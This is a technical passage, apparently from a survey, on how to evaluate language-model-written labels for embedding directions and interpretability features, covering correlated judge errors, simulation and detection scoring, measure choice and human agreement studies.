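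Murray and colleagues show that a raw similarity can be misleading. They compared labels from several OpenAI models for groups of scientific papers, and the average similarities to GPT-4o's labels were between 0.947 and 0.975. They then removed the key terms from the prompt, leaving only the titles of the most cited papers. The new labels were considerably different, relative to the normal variation between ten runs of the same prompt. Yet their similarity to the original labels was still about 0.92, the figure that De Rosa Palmini and colleagues took for strong agreement. The two studies used different text-embedding models, so their numbers can't be compared directly, and each must be judged against its own baseline.

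Naming the factors in a factor analysis is a closer parallel to naming directions. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied factor analysis to the scores of 60 language models on 44 tasks and found eight factors. For each factor, they gave two language models descriptions of the tasks with the strongest loadings, positive or negative, and asked for a name. The researchers then chose and refined the final names, which included "Domain QA", "Social & ethical judgment" and "Precision & fidelity".

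Maimon and colleagues say that the names were consistent across models and prompts, but they give no figures and list sensitivity to the prompt as a limitation. Consistency is also hard to judge. The factor called "Precision & fidelity" in their main text appears in an appendix as "Faithful Summarization & Quantitative Precision". A reader could treat these as the same label, or as different labels because the second includes summarization. Anyone who reports that labels agree needs to explain how they decided such cases.

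### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

Suppose three labellers are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least two of them are right is

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

so a majority vote is right 78.4 per cent of the time. With five labellers it rises to 83.7 per cent. But if the labellers always give the same answer, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, however many there are.

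Most panels fall somewhere in between. If each labeller's error has the same variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ errors has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)$$

The average of $m$ independent errors has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of labellers:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

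Five labellers with a correlation of $\rho = 0.6$ are equivalent to $5/3.4 \approx 1.5$ independent labellers. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, or about 1.7 here.

The accuracy of a vote depends on how the labellers' errors coincide, so the formula, which describes averages, doesn't give it directly. For example, if all five labellers give the same answer 60 per cent of the time and answer independently otherwise, their errors have a correlation of 0.6 and the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. That is about 5 percentage points better than a single labeller, compared with a gain of nearly 14 if their errors were independent.

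*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one chosen by most of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to no more than 2.6.

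All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9 per cent of those. If the judges had been independent, their unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong. The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of all items, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of that gap, even with access to the correct answers.

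Kohli points out that the best single judge did about as well as the panel on this test, at 71.8 per cent, and better on two others. But finding the best judge requires checking them all against known answers. The average judge was right about 67.5 per cent of the time, 4.5 points less than the panel. Using a panel therefore helps protect against picking a poor labeller, even though agreement among its members is weaker evidence than it seems.

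The pattern holds for many more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Some of this agreement must come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the rest. A panel labeling word lists can have the same problem, because a list can also have a plausible wrong label. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Switching to better models may therefore make a panel more accurate but its members less independent.

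Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted mistakes they would have made too. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that 14 models were good at recognising correct outputs but much less reliable at rejecting incorrect ones. Several models asked whether a proposed label fits are therefore likely to approve too many labels, so it is better to have them choose between rival labels.

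Models' errors could well be more correlated when labelling word lists than on multiple-choice tests, because all the labellers work from the same small sample, but nobody seems to have measured this. In the image study, De Rosa Palmini and colleagues checked 100 of the descriptions from which the labels were made and found that 17 left out details or were vague. One omitted a tent in a mountain scene, and adding more labellers would not help, because none of them could learn about the tent from that description. Similarly, five models could all choose "mammals" for Musil and Mareček's animal component, whether or not that is right.

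### Making the labellers more independent

The most direct way to address this problem is to give each model different words. One could take the 100 highest-scoring words on a direction, split them randomly into five lists of 20, give each list to a different model, and merge the labels. If the models still agree, the label doesn't depend on one particular list. This works only if the theme has that many words.

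Using models from different companies should help a little. Adding a person may help more, because people's errors are less alike. On Kohli's three main data sets, human annotators had an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8, while the nine models never got above 2.5.

Researchers can also estimate the correlation before relying on a panel. Şenel and colleagues' 110 categories can provide word lists with known names. Each model labels the same lists, with a few unrelated words mixed in so that the task isn't too easy, and a person marks each answer right or wrong. The average correlation between the models' errors then goes into the formula for the effective number. If five models count as only 1.5, the money for a sixth is better spent on testing the labels.

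## Scoring a label on words it was not written from

A labeller writes a label to fit the words it is shown, so a good fit to those words is weak evidence that the label is right. A stricter test gives the label, but not the original words, to a second judge called the scorer. The scorer predicts which words in a new set score high on the direction, and we compare its predictions with the real scores. The method comes from work on neurons but is simpler to apply to a static embedding.

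### Simulation

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the test for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 307,200 neurons. Lee and colleagues describe the steps for each neuron:

1. Run 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the strongest activations and ask for an explanation.
3. Give a simulator, also GPT-4, only the explanation and some new excerpts, and have it predict the activation on every token.
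4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

If $a_t$ is the actual activation on token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ is the prediction, and a bar marks an average, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A perfect simulator scores $r = 1$, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. Doubling every prediction leaves $r$ unchanged, so the simulator has to predict the pattern of the activations but not their size.

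Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI's summary says that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting. Using the original prompt and GPT-3.5 as the simulator, Lee and colleagues got average scores of only 0.10 to 0.12 on random neurons. Many neurons have no single theme to find, so such low averages don't mean that the labellers were bad.

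The choice of test excerpts also affects the scores. Bills and colleagues mixed excerpts on which the neuron was most active with random ones (top-and-random sampling). Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tried a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts in each neuron's file, which are the top ones, and none in the rest. Across 400 neurons, the rule's correlation averaged 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. The comparison is a little unfair, since GPT-4 wasn't told which excerpts were the top ones and Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data. But it shows that predictions can score well on such a test by distinguishing the two kinds of excerpt, without identifying the tokens that activate the neuron.

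### Cheaper scorers

Predicting an activation for every token takes a lot of computation. Paulo and colleagues proposed several less computationally intensive tests for SAE features. These features are zero on most text, so most of the prediction task is determining whether a feature is active. The researchers also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted 700 passages, and compared those ratings with each test's scores.

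| Test | What the scorer does with the label | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on each token | 0.60 |
| Detection | Decides whether a passage activates the feature | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate it | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | Measures how much more probable the label makes the passage | 0.34 |
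| Embedding | Compares the vectors of the label and the passage | 0.32 |

Testing one feature on 100 passages takes about 17,000 input tokens with detection and 105,000 with the version of simulation that uses fewer tokens. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.61 between the combined detection and fuzzing score and the simulation score. Detection and fuzzing, which use fewer tokens, are therefore related to simulation but can't simply replace it.

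Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature responds to "the" only in legal documents, and the label is "the word 'the'". This label scores well on fuzzing because the marked tokens are "the". It would score poorly on detection because the scorer would match it to almost every passage, including those outside legal documents. Kim and colleagues use both tests along with embedding scores.

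van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked whether a feature gets a similar score when someone repeats the test under slightly different conditions. They used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. They count anything below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the result for SAE features from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

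| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| The random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| The labeller | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection is the most stable of the three, but its scores still changed a great deal when new examples were drawn. The ten features that scored best on one draw were hardly more likely than chance to be among the ten best on another. This problem is easy to miss because average scores over many features stayed fairly stable. Fuzzing scores changed even when a label was reworded without changing its meaning, so fuzzing is a poor choice as the only test, even though it matches human ratings more closely.

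Chen found another problem with fuzzing. Neuronpedia stores tests in which the activating passages are 17 tokens long, and the most active token is exactly in the middle of 91 per cent of these passages. A rule of answering yes whenever the middle token is marked reached an accuracy of 0.979 on 500 features without using the label, compared with 0.838 for the LLM scorers. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the program's code, but a rule that only counts the marks, which depends less on this reconstruction, reached 0.969. The LLM scorers don't seem to have relied on the middle token, although only 16 items per scorer could have shown this.

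Chen's remedy is to report the best such rule beside every score and to repeat the test with shuffled explanations, giving each feature one written for another. On ordinary passages cut at random points, one commercial model had an average correlation of 0.331 when given the right explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, so its score depended on the explanations.

### Detection with single words

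A static embedding avoids much of this trouble. There are no passages to cut, and one can test thousands of words per direction instead of a few dozen passages. Fuzzing has no equivalent, because a single word has no neighbours to leave unmarked. Detection carries over easily:

1. Decide which words count as high, for example the top 1 per cent at the pole, before anyone writes a label.
2. Show the labeller some of these words and keep the rest for the test, including a few from the very top.
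3. Add a few thousand words drawn at random from the rest of the vocabulary, and shuffle.
4. Give the scorer the label and the words, without their scores, and ask which words fit.
5. Repeat the test with a label from another direction.

The scorer should preferably be a different model from the labeller. Step 5 is Chen's shuffling control. If "cooking" predicts the high words on a direction nearly as well as the proposed label "gardening" does, the scorer may be using a clue such as rarity or capital letters, or both labels may reflect a broader category, such as household words.

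The scorer can also rate each word from 0 to 10, and one can then correlate the ratings with the words' scores. This is simulation for single words. Such a correlation has a ceiling that depends on the direction. If a label simply divides the vocabulary into a share $p$ of words that fit and a share $1-p$ that don't, and the averages of the two groups differ by $d$ standard deviations, the correlation is

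$$r = d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

For a theme that covers 1 per cent of the words, $r$ is 0.70 if those words average 7 standard deviations above the rest, but only 0.30 if they average 3 above. A correlation of 0.30 may therefore be the highest possible for any yes-or-no label on a noisy direction.

### How the choice of test words changes the result

Suppose a vocabulary has 30,000 words, and the 300 with the highest scores on a direction count as high. The label "animals" fits 600 words in the vocabulary, of which 150 are high. Recall is the share of high words that the label fits, and precision is the share of fitting words that are high:

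$$\text{recall} = \frac{150}{300} = 50\% \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{150}{600} = 25\%$$

So the label doesn't fit half of the high-scoring words, and three quarters of the animals in the vocabulary don't score high. Yet the top ten words may all be animals, and someone who read only those would have no reason to doubt the label.

A test with equal numbers of high and other words would hide the problem too. Suppose it uses all 300 high words and 300 drawn at random from the other 29,700. The scorer, if it makes no mistakes, says yes to 150 of the high words. Only 450 of the 29,700 other words are animals, or 1.5 per cent, so the sample of 300 should contain four or five. The precision now appears to be

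$$\frac{150}{150 + 4.5} \approx 97\%$$

The label and the direction are the same as before. The only difference is that high words make up half of the test set, although they are just 1 per cent of the vocabulary. A precision figure is therefore meaningless unless the report also includes how the test words were sampled.

With that information, anyone can correct the figure. If $\pi$ is the share of high words in the vocabulary, $R$ is the recall and $F$ is the share of other words that the label fits, then

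$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.015} \approx 25\%$$

$F$ is hard to measure because it is small. A sample of 300 other words could easily contain three animals or six, which would give corrected precisions of 34 or 20 per cent. A sample of 3,000 should contain about 45, which gives a much steadier estimate. Words chosen because they nearly fit the theme, such as "saddle" for animals, are also useful, but their results should be reported separately because they are far more likely than random words to cause scoring errors.

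### Measures that favour labels of the wrong size

Many common scores that combine both kinds of mistake into a single number don't do it well. Suppose someone proposes "mammals" instead of "animals" for the same direction, and it fits 200 words, of which 140 are high. "Mammals" covers almost as many high words as "animals" and far fewer wrong ones, so it is clearly the better label.

| Measure | "Animals" | "Mammals" |
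|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 47% |
| Precision in the whole vocabulary | 25% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.742 | 0.732 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Correlation | 0.34 | 0.57 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of high words that the scorer accepts and the share of other words that it rejects. It is slightly higher for "animals" than for "mammals", because the 390 extra words wrongly accepted under "animals" are only 1.3 per cent of the other words. F1, which is $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$, is much higher for "mammals", and so is the correlation. Plain accuracy would be a worse measure than any of these, because it would be about 98 per cent for "animals" but about 99 per cent for a label that fits no words at all.

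Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures for this weakness. They started with the correct concept for a neuron, so they knew which inputs it covered. In one test they removed half of those inputs at random, which makes the concept too narrow. In the other they added as many wrong inputs as right ones, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows how often the scores fell noticeably on neurons and similar units in real vision and language models.

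| Measure | Concept too narrow | Concept too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 96% | 99% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation with top-and-random sampling | 88% | 60% |

AUC is the chance that the scorer rates a random high item above a random other item. Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests: the first three in the table, cosine similarity, and intersection over union, which always ranks labels in the same order as F1. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to rarity. When a neuron is active on more than 10 per cent of inputs, every measure except recall detects a concept that is too broad, but on rare concepts several of them hardly change. This matters a good deal for word embeddings,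 whose themes are usually rare.

These results cast some doubt on published scores. Bills and colleagues used top-and-random sampling, which favours broad labels. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even in the best-scoring explanations. Paulo and colleagues tested their labels on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, which may also have favoured broad labels.

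Passing the two tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons whose meaning they knew to check how well each measure ranked right explanations above wrong ones. Ordinary correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for F1, 0.77 for AUC and 0.66 for correlation with top-and-random sampling. For a word embedding, it seems best to report recall, corrected precision and the correlation over a random sample of the vocabulary.

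Tests that use new examples written from the label, like the one that gave SAGE its large lead, favor narrow labels instead. If the direction is about animals, a list of lions and tigers will score high, so the label "big cats" passes easily even though it leaves out most animals.

### A bad label or a bad direction

A low score doesn't show whether to change the label or the direction. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to separate the two by measuring four things:

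- **Clarity:** whether passages that a model writes from the label activate the feature more than random passages do.
- **Responsiveness:** whether natural passages that contain the concept activate it more than those that don't.
- **Purity:** whether the passages with the strongest activations all contain the concept.
- **Faithfulness:** whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

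One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Purity was high because the passages that activated it most strongly contained the word "belt", but clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts mostly writes about clothing. The feature is fine, but its label needs to be narrower. Another feature had a label that described its main theme, but its purity was low because it was also strongly active on unrelated text, and no label naming a single theme would fix that.

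A simulation score can miss such problems. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the 10 per cent of neurons with the best simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than average, and worse purity. Puri and colleagues also found that SAE features had purer activations than neurons (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). Clarity dropped further, to 0.46, in a dictionary with four times as many features. Narrow features seem harder to name exactly, and the same may be true of the narrow components that ICA finds in word embeddings.

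Low purity is ambiguous, since it can also mean that the label is too narrow. Clarity and responsiveness don't resolve this, because both rescale a version of AUC that often failed to detect narrow concepts in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. With a word embedding, one can look at the words the label misses. In the example above, 150 high words aren't animals. If they are words like "barn", "hay" and "tractor", the theme is probably farming and a new label will help. If they are words like "plaintiff", "verdict" and "lawsuit", the problem is the direction itself, which mixes two themes. If they have nothing in common and are mostly near the bottom of the 300, the cut-off was probably too generous.

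### Testing what a direction does

The other three concern what activates a feature, while faithfulness concerns the feature's effect on the model, which can be quite different. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on sentences about business and competition but makes the model write about war. Together, its inputs and its effect suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone.

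One test fixes a feature's activation at a high value while the model continues three short openings, such as "I think". Repeating this at four strengths gives 12 texts. Two other features, chosen at random, go through the same procedure. GPT-4o mini then sees the label and the three sets of texts and picks the set that best matches the label, a choice that guessing would get right one time in three.

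For one group of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, labels written from text that strongly activated a feature passed 49 per cent of the time. Labels written from the words the feature makes more probable passed 56 per cent of the time, although they were worse at predicting what activates it. Paulo and colleagues similarly found that features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly more interpretable effects.

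A static embedding is a table of word vectors, so on its own it has no output to test. Moving a word's vector along a direction only changes numbers in the table. If someone feeds the vectors to another program, such as a sentiment classifier, they can move a vector and see whether the classifier's answer changes. But the result depends on how that classifier uses the direction, and another classifier might not use it.

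The closest thing to an output is the prediction of neighbouring words in skip-gram training. Adding a small amount $\epsilon d$ to a word's vector changes its dot product with each neighbour vector $v'_u$ by $\epsilon\,(v'_u \cdot d)$. The words with the highest $v'_u \cdot d$ are therefore the neighbours whose probability grows most, and one could check whether they fit the label. This check requires the neighbour vectors, which published embeddings often leave out. It also tests the training program's predictions about nearby words, which are only loosely related to how people later use the embeddings.

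### Can a model judge single words?

All these tests assume that the scorer can tell which words fit a label. That is easy for "animals", apart from ambiguous words like "seal" and "bat", but harder for labels such as "things one can smell" or "exciting". Psychologists have collected human ratings of thousands of words on scales like these, so one can check how well models agree with people.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rated about 4,442 words with how people rated them. For each model and scale, they asked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

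| Kind of scale | Examples | Comparisons with no evidence of worse agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | Pleasantness, excitement, size | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | Smell, touch, hearing | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | Actions with the hands, legs or torso | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 produced all six of the successes on sensory and motor scales, and it also succeeded on all seven non-sensorimotor scales. It was one of two models in the study trained on images as well as text, and its gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on scales related to vision. The models were already old when the study appeared, so the gap between sensorimotor and non-sensorimotor scales is more informative than the number of successes.

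Newer models have closed much of the sensory gap. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 English nouns on 14 scales, using statements like "I relate this word to colour". The table shows the correlation with human ratings for some of them.

| Model | Average of all scales | Sensory scales | Motor scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
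| GPT-5.4 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.49 |

The strongest models now give good sensory ratings, but motor ratings are still weak and don't improve reliably with model size. The motor result comes from a single scale, so the question's wording may partly explain it. It is also unclear how much the models can still improve overall, because Chlapanis and colleagues give two estimates of the highest correlation a model could reach, given how much people differ: 0.89 in their main text and 0.78 in an appendix. The best model is well below the first figure and nearly at the second.

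The same models did much worse when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to freely list properties for abstract words. They mentioned emotions and inner states less often than people do, and no model's answers correlated with people's above 0.37. Listing properties isn't the same as labelling a direction, but the contrast suggests that models may be better at scoring than at labelling, because a labeller has to identify the relevant quality without being given it.

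Even a good scorer can make a label look bad when the theme is rare. Suppose a label fits exactly the 300 high words in the earlier example, and the scorer recognises all of them but also wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the other 29,700. Those 297 mistakes make the precision of a perfect label appear to be 300 out of 597, or about 50 per cent. A useful first step is to measure this error by giving the scorer categories with known members, such as Şenel and colleagues' lists, mixed with random words that a person has checked. A small model may be good enough for "animals", but the results for Gemma 3 4B suggest using a larger one for a label about smell or colour.

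## How far the labels agree with human judgement

A label can predict scores well in an automatic test and still seem wrong or vague to a person. Few researchers have asked people to check a language model's labels for a static word embedding. The most direct test comes from Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2025), who had a model name ICA components and then asked two people whether they agreed with the names. Their short Japanese conference paper, *単語埋め込みの独立成分分析の軸が解釈できる粒度はどれくらいか？*, is about how many components to extract.

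### A direct test on ICA components

Sato and colleagues ran FastICA on a 300-coordinate skip-gram embedding of 30,000 English words, using seven different numbers of components, from 10 to 300. They reversed signs where necessary so that each component's long tail was at the positive pole. They then gave the ten top words of each component to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that is now several generations old, and asked for a one-word category based on the words' meanings, or "No category" if it couldn't identify one.

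The model gave the label "Operating Systems" to a list with "microsoft", "unix", "linux" and "desktop", and "Cell biology" to one with "proteins", "membrane" and "dna". Both labels exceed the one-word limit. It gave no label to a list with "heart", "units", "cathar" and "televised".

| Components | Named by the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 190 | 63% |
| 200 | 117 | 59% |
| 100 | 42 | 42% |
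| 80 | 19 | 24% |
| 40 | 2 | 5% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

The share was highest at 300 components, the maximum for this embedding. Even at the low end, where the share was zero, some components may have had a clear theme. When the user asks for fewer components, FastICA first keeps only the highest-variance principal components, which tend to reflect word frequency and parts of speech. A model told to go by meaning might decline to label a list of adverbs, even though the list has an obvious grammatical theme.

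In the 300-component run, more skewed axes were easier to name, so skewness could be used to filter axes before labelling, which would take little compute. The top words on named axes were also closer in meaning according to WordNet, which arranges words in a hierarchy of categories. The path that two nouns shared in this hierarchy averaged 4.1 steps on named axes and 2.9 on the others. This measure is rough, since the calculation used the wrong sense of "os" in the computing list, the opening of the cervix.

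Even if every label were correct, much of the vocabulary would be left undescribed. The top-100 word lists for the 190 named axes contain 14,785 different words in total, so about half the vocabulary isn't on any of them.

### What the kappa measures

Two graduate students, one in information science and one in social science, judged 70 components, ten from each run, without knowing which run a component came from. They accepted a label if at least five of the ten words fitted it. When the model had given no label, they could still decide that the words had a category.

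| Outcome | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model declined, annotator found no category | 46 | 46 |
| Model declined, annotator found a category | 6 | 6 |
| Model gave a label, annotator rejected it | 0 | 1 |
| Model gave a label, annotator accepted it | 18 | 17 |

Cohen's kappa corrects the share of agreements for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ is the share expected if the model and the annotator had given their yes and no answers independently, in the same proportions. For the first annotator,

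$$p_o = \frac{46+18}{70} = 0.914 \qquad p_e = \frac{52 \times 46 + 18 \times 24}{70^2} = 0.576 \qquad \kappa = 0.798$$

For the second, $p_o$ is 0.900, $p_e$ is 0.583 and kappa is 0.760. Both results match the published values. A footnote in the paper gives the model's totals as 17 named and 53 declined, but the table implies 18 and 52. Since the table reproduces both kappas, the footnote is probably wrong.

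Sato and colleagues conclude from these values that the model's interpretations are reliable enough to use. The kappas do show that the model and the annotators largely agreed on which axes have a nameable theme. Easy cases don't explain this agreement, because leaving out the twenty axes from the two runs in which the model named nothing would lower the first annotator's kappa to 0.76 at worst.

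The evidence that the labels are right is much weaker, because it rests on only 18 labels. The other 46 of the first annotator's 64 agreements concern axes without a label. The first annotator accepted all 18 labels, but this would happen about 3 per cent of the time even if the true acceptance rate were 82 per cent, since $0.82^{18} \approx 0.03$. The second annotator accepted 17, which would be about as likely with a true rate of 73 per cent. The true rate could therefore be from about 73 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

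The test was also easy to pass. "Computers" or "technology" would fit at least five words on the operating-systems list, so the five-word rule can't distinguish a precise label from a broad one. The annotators never saw an axis paired with another axis's label, so nobody knows how many wrong labels they would have accepted.

Seeing the model's answer first may also have influenced the people judging the labels. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (2025) compared tools that help people label topics in document collections. Users often copied the model's suggestions, which made their labels more consistent. People who copy a suggestion will appear to agree with the model, and with each other, even if they haven't formed their own opinion.

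### The lists that the model declined

The first annotator found a category on 24 of the 70 axes, of which the model left 6 unlabelled. The second annotator found a category on 23, and the model left 6 of those unlabelled. Sato and colleagues print three of the disputed lists.

| Top words | Human category |
|---|---|
| black, white, racial, panther, blacks, races, klansmen, sabbath, morbid, holes | Race |
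| x, y, n, rangle, langle, p, qquad, cdots, frac, phi | Mathematical symbols |
| field, magnetic, fields, interest, electric, clone, carotene, generated, musicology, subfields | Science |

They suggest that the model may have avoided race and religion because of safety restrictions, and may not have recognised some symbols and abbreviations. On other lists, it was hard to find a category that covered all ten words. They conclude that the model is stricter than people.

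The mathematical list is a clear miss. "Langle", "qquad" and "frac" are commands in LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas, and a current model would very likely recognise them. The other two lists are more debatable. "Panther", "sabbath" and "holes" are probably on the first list because they often follow "black", so "race" fits only about six of the ten words. "Science" describes "interest" and "generated" poorly and would fit the top words of many other axes just as well, so declining to label that list seems at least as reasonable as naming it.

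The model and the annotators also followed different rules. The annotators needed only five of the ten words to fit a category, while the model was prompted for a category based on all ten, with no mention of exceptions. Including the five-word rule in the prompt might have removed some of the disagreement without any improvement in the model.

### When people write the labels

Liu and Han had people write labels for 150 of the ICA components they had found in three language models. They chose 50 per model at random from the components that had converged. Only five of the 150 came from the models' static input embeddings, and the rest describe how the models represent words in context.

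The annotators based each label on the highest-scoring examples. If the pattern was unclear, they also looked at examples with middling scores, scores near zero and scores at the opposite pole. They then wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that shouldn't, and revised the label until the results matched it. One component, labelled "After", scored −22.4 on "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", but only −1.0 when that word was changed to "when".

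Of the 150 components, 127 got a high-confidence label, 8 a medium-confidence one and 7 a low-confidence one. The other 8 remained unclear. A second expert then wrote new test sentences for each of the 127 high-confidence labels and ran them through the model. This expert found 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported, and rejected none.

The second expert had seen the original labels, so this isn't independent naming. But the labels had to predict scores on new sentences, which is a much harder test than fitting five words on a list.

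Even well-supported labels could be imprecise. The second expert gave "Scientific research, Citation" 9 points out of 10 but revised it to "scientific reference-title final period", because the component responds to the full stop after a title in a reference list. The original label describes the setting where this full stop occurs, so a reader who relied on it would expect the component to respond to scientific text in general.

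These results show what careful human labelling can achieve, but not how well a model would do. The 85 per cent of components with high-confidence labels also can't be compared directly with Gemini's 63 per cent, because Liu and Han's annotators had more evidence and many of their components were very narrow. They classed 54 of the 150 components as responding mainly to particular words. The four input-table components with confident labels were "kick", "smiley emoji", "where" and "sort", which leave little room for disagreement, whereas "cell biology" could easily have been "biochemistry" or "proteins".

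The share of dimensions that people can name also depends on how researchers obtained them. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues extracted 70 sparse dimensions from an image-recognition network and 68 from people's judgements of which images are alike. Two raters found about 9 and 7 per cent of them unclear. Sato and colleagues' annotators found no category for about two thirds of the axes, but many of those came from runs with few components.

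### Comparing human and model labels blind

Asking raters to compare labels without knowing who wrote them avoids several of these problems. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) did this for concepts inside a language model, each represented by a list of associated words. People first wrote names from the word lists alone. Raters then scored human-written, model-written and deliberately wrong names from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted the same lists.

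The model's names scored at least 4 in 79 per cent of cases, and the human names in 63 per cent. The wrong names, which came from similar concepts, scored far lower, so the raters weren't approving everything. The human names averaged 4.1 words, so a one-word limit can't explain why they did worse. Although this was a pilot study and the raters judged each name only on the words used to write it, it is the best evidence that models can name word lists at least as well as people do.

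In 2023, OpenAI reported that even GPT-4's explanations of neurons were worse than those written by paid human contractors. A year later, Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly matched a human labeller on SAE features in tests by Paulo and colleagues. The two studies labelled different things and used different measures, so they don't show exactly how fast models improved, but early results are a poor guide to current models.

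People's preferences are also an imperfect measure of label quality, because a fluent label can appeal to them more than an accurate one. Janssens et al. (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Topic Reduction for BERTopic on Social Media Data*, cite an earlier study in which people often preferred ChatGPT's topic labels to human-written ones. This suggests that ChatGPT's labels are readable, but doesn't show that they describe the topics better.

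In *C²R* (2026), people and GPT-5-mini follow the same instructions. They first describe in one sentence what an SAE feature responds to, then use that description to predict whether the feature is active in each of 15 examples. If people and the model also swapped descriptions, one could see whether a low score comes from the description or from the predictions. But 15 examples give only a rough score for a single feature. A judge who is right 80 per cent of the time would typically score between 70 and 90 per cent.

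### Names for topics and document clusters

Naming a topic from its keywords is almost the same task as naming a direction from its top words. Diego Kozlowski, Pradier and Benz (2026) tested topic naming in *Generative AI for automatic topic labelling*, using 104 topics in papers by biology professors in Switzerland. They gave GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini and Google's open Flan model ten keywords per topic. One prompt asked for a single word and another for one to three words. The researchers then scored the labels from 1 to 5, counting 3 or higher as acceptable.

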